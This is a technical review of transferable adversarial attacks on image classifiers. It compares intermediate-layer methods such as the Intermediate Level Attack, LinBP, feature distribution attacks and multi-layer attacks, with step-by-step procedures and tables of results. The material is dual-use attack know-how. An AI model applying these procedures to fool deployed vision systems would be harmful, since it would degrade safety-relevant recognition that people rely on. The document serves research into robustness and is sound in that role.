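Unlike the Activation Attack, the Intermediate Level Attack separates the choice of which direction to push the features in from the choice of layer. It takes the direction from an existing attack. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* that an ordinary adversarial image moves the features in roughly the right direction, since it transfers far better than random noise, but doesn't move them far enough.

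In pixels, the attacker can't make the change much larger without breaking the budget. The features have no such budget. Two perturbations that look equally faint can have very different effects at layer l, so the attacker can look for one whose effect there is larger. The procedure is:

1. Run a standard attack for ten steps to get an adversarial image x′. Huang and colleagues mostly use I-FGSM, which follows the sign of the classification loss's gradient without momentum.
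2. Compute the change this image makes at layer l, Δy′ = f_l(x′) − f_l(x). This is the guide, and it stays fixed.
3. Go back to the clean image and start a new perturbed image x″ from there.
4. Compute the new change, Δy″ = f_l(x″) − f_l(x), and the projection loss, −Δy″ · Δy′.
5. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then clip the image to the budget and to valid pixel values.
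6. Repeat the last two steps ten times.

The dot product is the length of Δy″ along the guide, multiplied by the guide's length. Since the guide is fixed, minimising the loss pushes the disturbance as far as possible in the guide's direction. The guide also gives the loss a nonzero gradient at the clean image, so the attack needs no random start.

A small invented example shows which changes score better under the loss. Suppose a layer has two activations and the guide is (3, 4), which has length 5. A new change of (6, 4) isn't quite parallel to the guide, but it scores higher than the original because it extends 6.8 along the guide's direction. A change of (9, −4) is longer but extends only 2.2 in that direction, because most of it is perpendicular to the guide. The attacker therefore accepts a less accurate direction in exchange for a larger change only when this lengthens the projection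 onto the guide.

Huang and colleagues also describe a flexible version, which they had used in 2018. It rewards the size of the disturbance and its agreement with the guide separately:

maximise α ‖Δy″‖ / ‖Δy′‖ + cos(Δy″, Δy′)

The attacker has to choose the weight α. With the best α for each target, the flexible version lowered accuracy by about one point more than the projection loss did. The best α differed from model to model, so an attacker without access to the target may not be able to tune it to get this gain.

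### The ResNet18 sweep

Huang and colleagues trained ResNet18 and three other classifiers on CIFAR-10, each with about 95% accuracy on clean images. They used ResNet18 as the surrogate and attacked the output of its first convolution, the batch normalisation after it, each of its four stages, and its final linear layer. The budget was only about 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table gives each network's accuracy after the flexible attack with α = 3, from the 2018 paper.

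| Attacked layer (index) | ResNet18 (surrogate) | SENet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution (0) | 12.3% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| Batch normalisation (1) | 12.6% | 36.5% | 38.5% | 46.0% |
| Stage 1 (2) | 15.4% | 42.6% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| Stage 2 (3) | 12.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Stage 3 (4) | 7.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 36.1% |
| Stage 4 (5) | 5.5% | 42.4% | 43.2% | 57.0% |
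| Final linear layer (6) | 6.0% | 43.4% | 44.9% | 58.0% |
| I-FGSM alone, 20 steps | 3.3% | 44.4% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Index 4 was the best layer against all three other networks. It comes after the 13th of ResNet18's 17 main convolutional layers, at 76% depth, well beyond the middle layer that Lu and colleagues recommend for VGG-16. One stage later, the attack had almost no advantage left over I-FGSM. The sweep has only one measurement per stage, so the real peak could lie inside the third or fourth stage, and the drop could be more gradual than it looks.

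With the projection loss, the same attack at index 4 reduced DenseNet121's accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 45.8% for I-FGSM alone. ResNet18 kept 7.6% accuracy at index 4, but its accuracy fell to 1.8% at index 5, the best layer for fooling it. That was lower than the 3.3% that I-FGSM achieved by attacking the output directly. For the other three surrogates, the best layer for fooling the surrogate itself was also later than the best layer for fooling other networks.

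This is direct evidence for one part of the tradeoff, because with the same surrogate, budget and kind of loss, the attack was strongest on the surrogate at a deeper layer than the one where it transferred best. But the rest of the curve does not rise smoothly toward index 4. Attacking the first convolution did more damage to every other network than attacking the end of stage 1, so going deeper sometimes weakened both the attack on the surrogate and its transfer.

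The choice of layer mattered even more when the starting attack already transferred fairly well. I-FGSM with momentum reduced DenseNet121's accuracy to 35.1% before any refinement. Refining it with the flexible attack at index 4 lowered accuracy to 30.3%, but refining at any other layer weakened the attack, leaving accuracy between 37.4% and 44.2%. Huang and colleagues give a rule for choosing the layer from the surrogate's disturbances, and they report that refinement at a single layer also helps an attack that targets all layers.

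### Three factors

In the 2019 paper, Huang and colleagues explain the peak with three factors, which do not include the feature divergence they had proposed a year earlier.

Alignment is how closely the guide matches the best transfer direction, which is the direction within the pixel budget that fools the most networks in some large set. Nobody can compute this direction for all networks, so it was estimated with a perturbation made to fool all four CIFAR-10 classifiers in the experiment. In ResNet18, the angle between this perturbation's effect on a layer and that of an I-FGSM perturbation shrank with depth, which suggests that I-FGSM is a better guide at later layers.

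The shrinking angle is weaker evidence than it seems. ResNet18 was one of the four networks, so both perturbations had to fool it. Both have to push away from the correct class near its output, so they would probably align there even if they had little in common in earlier layers.

Huang and colleagues tested this factor by replacing I-FGSM's perturbation with the four-network perturbation as the guide. As they had predicted, the attack improved a great deal at early layers and very little at late ones. The overall improvement isn't surprising, because the new guide contains information about the networks under attack. But the larger gain at early layers shows that they had done badly partly because the guide was poor there, and not just because early features are weak places to attack.

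The second factor is that the rest of the network becomes more linear as the attacked layer gets deeper. The projection loss treats the boundary between a right and a wrong answer as a flat surface perpendicular to the guide. The real boundary bends because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the features. Fewer of these functions remain after a deeper layer, so the flat approximation improves with depth and is exact at the final layer. Huang and colleagues expect only this factor to matter for fooling the surrogate, which involves no transfer. This would explain why the best layer for fooling ResNet18 is so late.

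The third factor, though, is that the surrogate's boundary may become too linear beyond some depth. The attacker cares about the boundary that networks have in common, which Huang and colleagues picture as the majority vote of many networks. At the surrogate's last layer, the surrogate's boundary is perfectly flat, but the common boundary probably isn't flat in the same feature space. If so, an attack that fits the surrogate's boundary exactly would fit the common one badly.

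To test this, they inserted three extra linear layers before the end of ResNet18, with a nonlinear activation after each new layer in one version and none in the other. The attack lost less of its transfer at late layers in the version with activations. It also did worse at earlier layers of that network, which fits the second factor, since the activations added more nonlinear functions between those layers and the output.

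This result supports their account but doesn't prove it. Consecutive linear layers with no activations between them are equivalent to a single linear layer, so the version without activations mostly gives the attacker more copies of the output to attack. The experiment also changed more than linearity, because activations allow the new layers to learn different features, which may be more specialised or less so.

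Two rising factors and one falling factor can explain any curve with a single peak, but they do not predict where the peak will be. Nor do they explain why attacking the end of stage 1 transferred worse than attacking the first convolution. The attack that supplies the guide also seems to affect which layer is best. When Huang and colleagues started from I-FGSM, layer 4 was best for SENet18, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet. When they started from FGSM, which takes only one step, the best layer was 6 for SENet18, 5 for DenseNet121 and 4 for GoogLeNet. Some of the differences between layers were small, such as the 0.1 points between layers 5 and 6 for DenseNet121. But the networks share the same features whichever attack supplies the guide, so divergence alone can't easily explain the change.

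### Keeping the late layers

Guo, Li and Chen (2020) independently tested linearity in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. Most of the nonlinear functions in these networks are ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. Guo and colleagues removed all the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, then attacked its output with I-FGSM at ε = 0.03, or about 8 out of 255. The attack's success rate against a wide ResNet rose from 64.32% to 76.70%, even though removing the ReLUs had made the VGG-19 a worse classifier. Fine-tuning the changed network for the best length of time raised the success rate to 91.36%.

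Guo and colleagues then developed LinBP, which gets this benefit without changing the network's predictions. It runs the image through the surrogate as usual but ignores the late ReLUs when it computes the gradient. At the same budget, LinBP had an average success rate of 78.38% over five CIFAR-10 targets, compared with 73.54% for the Intermediate Level Attack and 51.53% for I-FGSM. For a fair comparison, they began ignoring ReLUs at the same layer where they applied the Intermediate Level Attack.

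The Intermediate Level Attack discards everything after the chosen layer. According to the divergence hypothesis, this helps because the discarded features belong only to the surrogate. But LinBP keeps all of those layers and their weights, optimises the final classification loss, and transfers at least as well, so late layers can't be useless for transfer. Much of the harm they do in an ordinary attack may come from how their nonlinear functions filter the gradient.

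Guo and colleagues draw a similar but more cautious conclusion. They note that the Intermediate Level Attack and the Activation Attack both use simpler losses than cross-entropy at the end of a deep network, but leave to future work whether this partly explains the attacks' success. Linearity is probably not the whole explanation, because a better guide still seems to help. On ImageNet at ε = 0.05, LinBP had an average success rate of 75.53% and the Intermediate Level Attack 67.76%, but using LinBP's result as the guide for the Intermediate Level Attack raised the average to 83.62%.

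Guo and colleagues' results are consistent with the claim that too much linearity hurts transfer, because the two experiments changed different things. Guo and colleagues made the late part of the network more linear as a function of an earlier layer's output, which should help transfer, given the second factor. Huang and colleagues warned about attacks on the late layers themselves.

### Better guides

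Later versions of the attack mostly changed the guide and kept a single intermediate layer. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) and its extension, *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (2022), use every step of the starting attack instead of only its final image. The attacker records the change in the features and the classification loss at each step, then fits a linear regression that predicts the loss from the features. The regression's weights become the new guide. This method relies on the assumption behind the second factor, that the loss is close to linear in the features at the attacked layer.

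*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) instead examines how far the attacker should depart from the guide. In two-stage attacks, the final disturbance drifts away from the guide's direction, which greatly weakens the attack. The paper's one-stage method keeps the direction exactly while making the disturbance larger. It outperformed earlier attacks on several kinds of target, including vision transformers. This result counts against Huang and colleagues' view that an attacker should accept some drift from the guide's direction in exchange for a larger disturbance, but it does not settle which layer is best.

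### Targets with the same task

In both of the original studies, every target did the same classification task as the surrogate and was trained on the same dataset, which is the main limit on the case for deep layers. The experiments show that attacks on late features can transfer from one classifier to another. They included no detector, segmentation model or classifier with a different set of classes, so they are evidence only about cross-model transfer.

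Inkawhich and colleagues say they expect deep features to match because the attacker trains the surrogate on data from the same distribution as the target's. There is reason to expect similar late features in two networks trained to separate dogs from planes, but less reason when the target is trained to read text or outline a road.

Measurements of feature similarity don't show how quickly the overlap between models disappears. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, develop similar features, so the overlap can survive a change of classes. But when Kapoor and colleagues tested separately trained ImageNet networks on 17 sets of images unlike their training photos, the early layers stayed closely aligned and the deeper layers did not. The deeper layers diverged more the further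 the images were from the training data, even though the networks had learned the same task.

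## The case for attacking several layers at once

The best single layer has varied with the surrogate, the training data and the loss, and an attacker who can't see the target has little way of knowing which result applies. But the attacker doesn't have to bet on one layer, because the loss can add up the change at several:

maximise Σ_l λ_l D( f_l(x + δ), f_l(x) ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

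Here λ_l is the weight the attacker gives to layer l.

Besides hedging, there are two reasons to attack several layers at once. First, a perturbation that scores well at one layer may exploit a peculiarity of the surrogate's features there. Few perturbations can exploit separate peculiarities at five layers, so one that scores well at all five is more likely to rely on something other networks share. Second, a disturbance can fade before it reaches the output, and adding a loss at a later layer favors disturbances that persist at least that far.

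### All layers together

In 2018, Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, added two terms to an ordinary output-loss attack. The attacker maximises:

L( f(x + δ), y ) + λ Σ_l ‖ T(f_l(x + δ)) − T(f_l(x)) ‖₂ + η Σᵢ |Rᵢ(δ)|

The first term is cross-entropy, and the second is the feature change summed over layers. T takes the square root of each activation's size and keeps its sign, so that a few very large activations don't dominate. Zhou and colleagues also scale the activations so that each layer counts about equally. In the third term, Rᵢ(δ) is the average of the perturbation over a 3×3 patch of pixels. Neighbouring changes of opposite sign cancel in this average, so the term favours smooth perturbations, which later convolutions are less likely to filter out.

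With Inception-v3 as surrogate and ε = 16, the all-layer attack cut Inception-v4's accuracy to 22.1%, compared with 67.7% for I-FGSM and 47.3% for the momentum version. With VGG-16 as surrogate, I-FGSM did slightly more damage to Inception-v4, cutting its accuracy to 24.5%, compared with 28.1% for the all-layer attack. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as surrogate, the all-layer attack and the momentum version tied at 33.2%.

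Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to vanishing gradients. In a deep network, the gradient of the output loss is tiny by the time it reaches the pixels, while the gradient of an intermediate loss passes through fewer layers. They found much larger gradients in VGG-16, which has fewer layers, and this would explain why intermediate losses didn't help there. However, their attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient moves a pixel as far as a large one. The intermediate losses probably help by changing the direction of the step.

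When Zhou and colleagues removed each term in turn, the feature term accounted for most of the gain against ordinary classifiers, and the smoothing term helped against classifiers trained on adversarial images. They did not compare attacking all layers with attacking one, so their results support attacking features but don't show that attacking many layers works better. The two ResNets have too many layers to use them all, so they picked a few late blocks in one network and a few early blocks in the other.

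### The feature distribution attack

A fair test of several layers needs a strong single-layer attack to compare against. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, built one by fixing a weakness of the Activation Attack, which copies the activations of a single image. One photo of a plane is a poor guide to planes in general. They instead trained a small auxiliary classifier for each layer and class, which reads the activations at that layer and estimates the probability that the picture belongs to the class. The surrogate's own weights stay fixed. The best version of the attack is:

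maximise p_l(t | x + δ) + η ‖ f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x) ‖₂ / ‖ f_l(x) ‖₂

Here t is the chosen wrong class and p_l is the auxiliary classifier's probability for it. The first term pulls the features toward the new class, and the second pushes them away from their original values. Although the second term has a weight of one millionth, it raised targeted success from 18.1% to 30.9% with DenseNet-121 as surrogate and ResNet-50 as target, compared with 2.2% for a momentum attack on the surrogate's output. Perhaps the second term has the larger influence once p_l is close to 1 and the first term has almost no gradient left.

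The layer sweep covered three ImageNet classifiers at ε = 16. Targeted success peaked after 42 of DenseNet-121's 58 dense layers (72% depth) and after 12 of ResNet-50's 16 blocks (75%), and the peak stayed there when the target changed. VGG-19 was a poor surrogate at every layer tested, with an average targeted success of 2.3% at best. Attacks on early layers caused many errors, but the target seldom gave the chosen answer. This suggests that early and late layers contribute different things to an attack, which favours combining them.

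Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the peak to a shift from task-specific to model-specific features. On their account, the early layers build the features that the data and task require, and any good network for that task will build similar ones. The remaining layers process these features in a way that is specific to each network. The peak occurs where the early stage ends, when the class is already recognisable but the features are not yet specific to the surrogate.

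As evidence, they measured how closely the auxiliary classifiers at each layer agreed with the surrogate's final output. Agreement was low in the early layers and rose sharply after the best layer to attack. But agreement would rise toward the output in any network, because the last auxiliary classifiers receive almost the same activations as the output layer. A better test would check whether late auxiliary classifiers agree with the surrogate more than they agree with other networks on the same images.

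The account also uses "task-specific" differently from Yosinski and colleagues, who treated suitability for one task as a limit on how far features transfer. But an attacker targeting another ImageNet classifier wants to disrupt features specific to ImageNet.

### Adding layers one at a time

The low agreement at the best layer also shows a weakness of attacking that layer alone. An image's features there can resemble a plane's without even the surrogate classifying the image as a plane. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) therefore sums the feature distribution loss over several layers with equal weights, and in some versions adds cross-entropy at the output.

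A greedy search on 200 images chose the layers. It started with the best single layer, then repeatedly added the layer that helped most until extra layers stopped helping, at about five. In ResNet-50, the search picked layers at 75%, 44%, 56%, 81% and 38% depth, in that order, measured in blocks. In DenseNet-121, it picked 62%, 31%, 48%, 86% and 28%, measured in dense layers. The search never chose a layer in the first quarter of either network.

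The table gives targeted success rates at ε = 16, averaged over 75,000 attacks. For comparison, a momentum attack on the output alone reached 3.0% from ResNet-50 and 2.3% from DenseNet-121.

| Intermediate layers attacked | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Same, with output loss | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | Same, with output loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 37.4% |
| 2 | 28.4% | 51.7% | 22.3% | 40.5% |
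| 3 | 31.0% | 55.2% | 22.2% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 38.1% | 57.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| 5 | 38.6% | 57.9% | 44.4% | 50.1% |

Attacking five layers roughly doubles the targeted success rate of attacking one, but which layers the attacker adds matters more than how many. With DenseNet-121 as surrogate, adding a second and third layer raised success by about two points in total, while adding a fourth, near the output, raised it by 21. With ResNet-50, attacking a single layer together with the output loss worked slightly better (40.3%) than attacking five intermediate layers without it (38.6%). Much of the benefit seems to come from combining a middle or late-middle layer with either a layer near the output or the output loss itself, although adding more layers still helps.

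The increase in overall errors was much smaller, because attacking one layer already caused so many. DenseNet-121 misclassified 90.3% of the images made by attacking one layer of ResNet-50 and 94.2% of those made by attacking five. An attacker who only wants the target model to be wrong therefore gains little from attacking the extra layers.

The search used one target per surrogate, but the layers it found also worked against other targets. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, targeted success against a VGG-16 not used in the search rose from 13.6% with one layer to 31.0% with five, and to 43.5% when the output loss was added. Inkawhich and colleagues also found that their multi-layer attack using one surrogate almost always beat an output-loss attack using an ensemble of up to five. The ensemble attack improved most when a network related to the target was added.

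These comparisons give the feature attacks an advantage, because their auxiliary classifiers need the surrogate's training data, while the output-loss attacks need only the finished network. A reviewer pointed this out on NeurIPS's review page for *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020), and also asked whether taking the layers before each pooling step would work as well as the greedy search. Another reviewer noted that the paper did not give the extra computing time. An attacker who wants to be able to target any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through five layers has to train 5,000 auxiliary classifiers. These points do not affect the comparison between one layer and five, since both use the same method.

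### Disruption inside the surrogate and the target

The auxiliary classifiers also let Inkawhich and colleagues follow an attack through both networks. They define disruption at a layer as the rise in the estimated probability of the chosen class:

disruption_l = p_l(t | x + δ) − p_l(t | x)

Disruption is narrower than disturbance. An attack that scrambles the features without making them resemble the chosen class has a large disturbance but almost no disruption.

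In tests on 5,000 images per attack, the output-loss attack caused high disruption only in the last few layers of the surrogate and very little anywhere in the target. It still made the target misclassify about 45% of images, so it must have disturbed the target's features, but not toward the chosen class.

The single-layer feature attack caused high disruption through the middle of both networks, but disruption dropped sharply in the last few layers. Adding a second, earlier layer raised disruption in the early part of both networks. Going from two layers to four brought in a layer close to the output and raised disruption in the late part. The output loss mainly raised disruption in the final layers, where the single-layer attack had lost its effect.

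This is the best evidence that the layers complement each other, because the changes appear inside a target model that the attacker did not use to compute the perturbation. The surrogate's curves are less informative because the attack maximises the probabilities that define disruption in that model.

### Different training data

In all the results above, the surrogate and target were trained on the same photos. For a stricter test, Inkawhich and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into broader ones, such as "bird", and made two datasets, A and B, of 15 classes each. The datasets share ten class names but no photos. For example, the birds in A include jays and magpies, and those in B include robins and chickadees. The table gives targeted success with ResNet-50 as surrogate and DenseNet-121 as target.

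| Surrogate's data, then target's | Momentum attack on output | One layer | Five layers | Five layers with output loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 11.7% | 45.8% | 61.9% | 63.1% |
| All of ImageNet, then B | 3.3% | 21.0% | 45.5% | 36.3% |
| A, then all of ImageNet | 0.9% | 6.9% | 12.2% | 12.6% |

Attacking five layers beat attacking one in every row. In the middle row, it more than doubled targeted success and raised the error rate from 38.6% to 59.2%, a far larger increase than when both networks were trained on the same data. This fits the hedging argument, since attacking several layers raised the error rate most where attacking one layer did poorly.

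The output loss, however, lowered targeted success by nine points in the middle row. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest this is because the decision boundaries of a 1,000-class network differ too much from those of a 15-class network. So the output loss can weaken the attack when the target has a different set of classes, even though it helped more than any other part of the attack when the classifiers were similar.

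For the surrogates trained on A and B, they repeated the layer search using A, and all five selected layers were late, between 69% and 94% depth. The same architecture, ResNet-50, had given layers between 38% and 81% when trained on all of ImageNet. The Activation Attack's best layers in DenseNet-121 were also deeper on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. An attacker who targets several layers still has to choose them, and a good choice for one network may not suit the same architecture trained on other data.

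### The price of a shared budget

The main objection to attacking several layers is that the same pixel changes have to disrupt all of them. In an invented example, an image has three pixels, and each can change by at most 1 in either direction. Pixel changes of δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ produce a change of 3δ₁ + δ₂ + 2δ₃ at layer A and δ₁ − 2δ₂ + 2δ₃ at layer B. Maximizing the change at A alone gives pixel changes of (1, 1, 1), which produce a change of 6 at A and 1 at B. Maximizing the sum gives (1, −1, 1), which produces 4 at A and 5 at B. A loses a third of its change because raising the second pixel increases the change at A but reduces the change at B by more.

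If the search finds the best perturbation, an attack on one layer always disrupts that layer at least as much as an attack that shares the same budget among several layers. Attacking several layers is worthwhile only if the target depends on the other layers too, or if the attacker doesn't know which layer matters.

Two results show some of this drawback, with the attack becoming better at producing the chosen answer but slightly worse at producing any error. Adding a fourth layer doubled targeted success from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 but lowered the error rate from 95.1% to 92.9%. Adding the output loss to an attack on a single layer of ResNet-50 also raised targeted success, but DenseNet-121's error rate fell from 90.3% to 84.4%.

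Competition between layers for the limited pixel changes probably weakened the four-layer attack only slightly. In another experiment, Inkawhich and colleagues started from random noise and set no limit on the pixel changes. If the competition mattered much, removing the limit should have increased the four-layer attack's lead over the single-layer attack. With the output loss included and ResNet-50 as surrogate, the lead against DenseNet-121 was 19 points without the limit and 17 with it. Against VGG-16, it was about 18 points in both cases. The comparison is rough, because the unlimited attack also ran for 200 steps instead of ten.

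### Refining at a single layer

In a more direct test of the all-layer attack, Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of it with ten steps followed by ten steps of the Intermediate Level Attack at one layer, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. On 5,000 ImageNet photos, switching to the single-layer attack halfway lowered Inception-v4's accuracy from 21.5% to 16.3% and Inception-ResNet-v2's from 26.0% to 21.7%. The layer they used, Conv2d_4a_3x3, comes early in the network, so the result is not evidence for attacking deep layers.

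Zhou and colleagues' code was not available, so Huang and colleagues reimplemented the attack. If their version was weaker than the original, the refinement would look better by comparison. Huang and colleagues also label the refined result as coming from the optimal layer, which elsewhere in the paper means the layer that did best against the target models. An attacker without access to the target might not find that layer.

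On CIFAR-10, refinement lowered the target's accuracy in all 12 pairs of different networks, by 3 to 8 points. Huang and colleagues don't discuss how the starting attack affects the refined images, but their tables give the figures. Before refinement, the all-layer attack was clearly stronger than plain I-FGSM in every pair. After refinement at the best layer, images that began with the all-layer attack did more damage in only three pairs, less in eight and the same in one, though most of the differences were about a point. Emphasising one good layer therefore seems to provide most of what the all-layer attack adds, at least for classifiers trained on the same data.

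This counts against including every layer with equal weight. It is weaker evidence against attacking a few chosen layers, which Huang and colleagues did not test. The refined attack is also a mixture, since it uses the all-layer perturbation as its guide.

### Detectors and segmentation models

An attacker who doesn't know the target's task has the most to gain from attacking several layers, but Zhou and colleagues tested this only on classifiers, as did Inkawhich and colleagues. The few relevant results from other attacks suggest that extra layers add little on other tasks. Naseer and colleagues attacked detectors and segmentation models and saw no notable benefit from distorting several layers, and adding a second layer to Ban and Dong's attack barely increased the damage to a detector.

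The output loss is the most doubtful part of the recipe for such targets. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) shows examples from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer, with one simple output layer for classification and another for segmentation. Attacks on the classification loss left the predicted outlines nearly unchanged, and an attack on the segmentation loss failed to change the predicted class in three of six images. An output loss can still help when it matches the target's task. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), a task-agnostic attack on DINOv2 did not outperform an attack aimed directly at the depth estimator's output.

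Recent work on other tasks also combines losses, though not always across layers. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) attacks a detector and a segmentation model built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. It reports that the gradients of different tasks conflict and builds the perturbation in two stages to reduce the conflict. *FSPGD* (2025) attacks intermediate features of segmentation models with two losses. One makes the features of separate objects of the same class less similar, and the other moves the features away from their clean values. The attack emphasises the first loss in early steps and the second in later ones. An attacker could similarly change the weights of losses on different layers during the attack, instead of keeping them fixed.

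*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) comes closest to the method of Inkawhich and colleagues. It argues that attacks on deep features transfer better between architectures but lack guidance at the output, and it proposes combining feature attacks with such guidance. The disruption measurements showed the same weakness in classifiers, where the single-layer attack lost its effect in the last few layers.

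## Whether the best layer depends on the target's task

The three positions differ most on what an attacker should do when the target changes. If the early features are the ones all vision systems share, the attacker should move toward the input as the target's task becomes less like the surrogate's. If the best layer is the deepest one that the surrogate and target share, the choice also depends on the target but could fall at almost any depth. An attacker who spreads the loss over several layers hopes to avoid having to choose one. Few layer sweeps keep the attack the same while changing the kind of target, which they must do to test these views.

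### Architecture, data and output

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) attacked networks' outputs rather than a layer inside them, but it tested changes of architecture, training data and task separately. Its perturbations transferred mostly between networks with the same architecture. Images perturbed to attack one detector cut the mAP of the same type of detector trained on a different dataset from 58.70 to 13.14.

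Zhang and colleagues call a different dataset another domain, whereas Wang and colleagues use "cross-domain" only when the task changes as well.

Inkawhich and colleagues found that the curve of attack success over layers kept its shape when they changed the target's architecture. They didn't change the target's task, so the curve might still differ for a target that identifies birds or draws boxes around objects.

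### The Beyond ImageNet Attack

Zhang and colleagues designed the Beyond ImageNet Attack for an attacker who knows nothing about the target's training data. The attacker has ImageNet and a classifier trained on it, and uses them to train a generator G with weights θ:

minimise cos( f_l(x′), f_l(x) ) over θ, averaged over ImageNet photos x

where x′ is the generator's output G(x), clipped so that no pixel differs from x by more than ε = 10. The generator shrinks the picture, processes the result and enlarges it again to the original size. It trains for one pass over about 1.2 million photos. After that, it can perturb pictures from any source without the surrogate.

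A layer sweep with a generator is harder to interpret than one with an iterative attack, because the generator has learned to disrupt layer l only on ImageNet photos. If it does little damage to a bird classifier, the classifier may not depend on the features of layer l, or the generator may be bad at disrupting those features in pictures of birds.

Zhang and colleagues attacked classifiers for seven other datasets. Four (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN) are coarse-grained, with broad classes such as "cat" or a single digit. The other three are fine-grained, with classes that differ in small details, and cover 200 kinds of bird, 196 models of car and 100 models of aircraft. The table gives the targets' average accuracy after an attack at the layer used in the main experiments. Depth is measured in convolutional layers for the VGGs and ResNet-152, and in dense layers for DenseNet-169.

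| Surrogate | Attacked layer | Depth | Coarse-grained targets | Fine-grained targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | | 85.42% | 90.85% |
| VGG-16 | Maxpool.3 | 54% | 59.94% | 51.07% |
| VGG-19 | Maxpool.3 | 50% | 59.93% | 58.71% |
| ResNet-152 | Conv3_8 | 23% | 64.59% | 47.08% |
| DenseNet-169 | DenseBlock.2 | 22% | 66.73% | 29.23% |

DenseNet-169 did the least damage to the coarse-grained targets and by far the most to the fine-grained ones. The best surrogate therefore depends on the target's domain too, which suggests that the two groups of targets differ in more than the depth of their shared features.

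### The sweep over domains

Zhang and colleagues trained generators against a range of layers, from shallow to deep, in all four surrogates. They plotted average accuracy separately for coarse-grained targets, fine-grained targets and ImageNet classifiers. In general, attacks on shallow and middle layers transferred better to other datasets, and attacks on deep layers transferred better to other ImageNet classifiers. Their text names specific layers only for ResNet-152. The last column below gives the widest patch of the image that can affect one activation, which follows from the network's design.

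| Targets | More effective layer in ResNet-152 | Depth (convolutional layers) | Widest patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | Conv2_3 | 10 of 151 (7%) | 35 pixels |
| Fine-grained | Conv3_8 | 34 of 151 (23%) | 155 pixels |
| ImageNet | Conv5_3 | 151 of 151 (100%) | Whole picture |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that low-level features are more similar across domains and that high-level features are more specific to one domain. The tradeoff between generality and strength predicts this order. The order also agrees with Ban and Dong's sweep, in which the best blocks were closer to the input for fine-tuned targets than for ImageNet.

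Zhang and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Inkawhich and colleagues, who found that the best layer stayed the same when they changed the target's architecture rather than its domain. The simplest reading is that the best layer depends on the target's training data and not on its architecture. But the two studies used different attacks, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether architecture affects the best layer. They attacked three architectures for each fine-grained dataset but averaged the results in their layer sweep. Architecture clearly affects how much damage an attack does. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, accuracy on birds fell to 32.74% for a ResNet-50 and to 58.04% for an SE-ResNet-101. A separate curve for each architecture would show whether the best layer changes too.

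The advantage of deep layers on ImageNet may also be partly an artefact of the averaging. In the main results, the ImageNet average covers seven classifiers, including the surrogate. Huang and colleagues found that the best layer for fooling a surrogate is deeper than the best layer for transfer, so if Zhang and colleagues averaged the layer sweep in the same way, including the surrogate would favour deep layers.

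Random variation between training runs matters less. Zhang and colleagues trained the VGG-16 generator with five random seeds, and the standard deviation was about 0.3 points on coarse-grained datasets and between 0.7 and 1.9 points on fine-grained ones, so a gap of several points between two layers is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Picture size and normalisation

The coarse-grained pictures are also much smaller. Those in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN are 32 pixels wide and those in STL-10 are 96, while ImageNet pictures are 224 and those in the fine-grained datasets are 448. Zhang and colleagues mention resolution only to explain why two refinements of their attack helped more on some datasets than on others, but it could also explain why the best layer changed.

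A unit at Conv3_8 can respond to a patch 155 pixels wide, nearly five times the width of a CIFAR image. A generator trained to disrupt that layer may learn patterns too large to fit in the image. At Conv2_3 the widest patch is 35 pixels, so patterns that disrupt this layer can nearly fit. This may be why the shallow layer works better on small images, whether or not its features are more general.

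The coarse-grained average mostly reflects the two CIFAR datasets, which have the smallest pictures. When the generator attacked Conv3_8 of ResNet-152, they accounted for 83% of the accuracy lost across the four coarse-grained datasets. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, but its classifier lost 8 points of accuracy while the CIFAR-10 classifier lost 28. Subject matter can't account for that difference, but picture size might, as might the two classifiers' architectures or training.

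Another experiment fits the idea that image size matters. Zhang and colleagues trained a generator on 5,794 bird pictures, with a bird classifier as surrogate, and used it to attack models from other domains. Targets that take pictures of 224 pixels or more lost between 25 and 34 points of accuracy, while those that take smaller pictures lost between 4 and 20. If early features were equally useful to every domain, the losses should have been more even. The small training set may also have limited the generator, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that attackers need a large dataset such as ImageNet.

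Picture size can't explain all of the sweep's results, though. Fine-grained pictures are twice as wide as ImageNet's, so if the best layer depended on matching pattern size to picture size, it would be at least as deep for fine-grained pictures as for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues found that it was shallower. The move from Conv5_3 to Conv3_8 is therefore better evidence for an effect of domain than the further move to Conv2_3.

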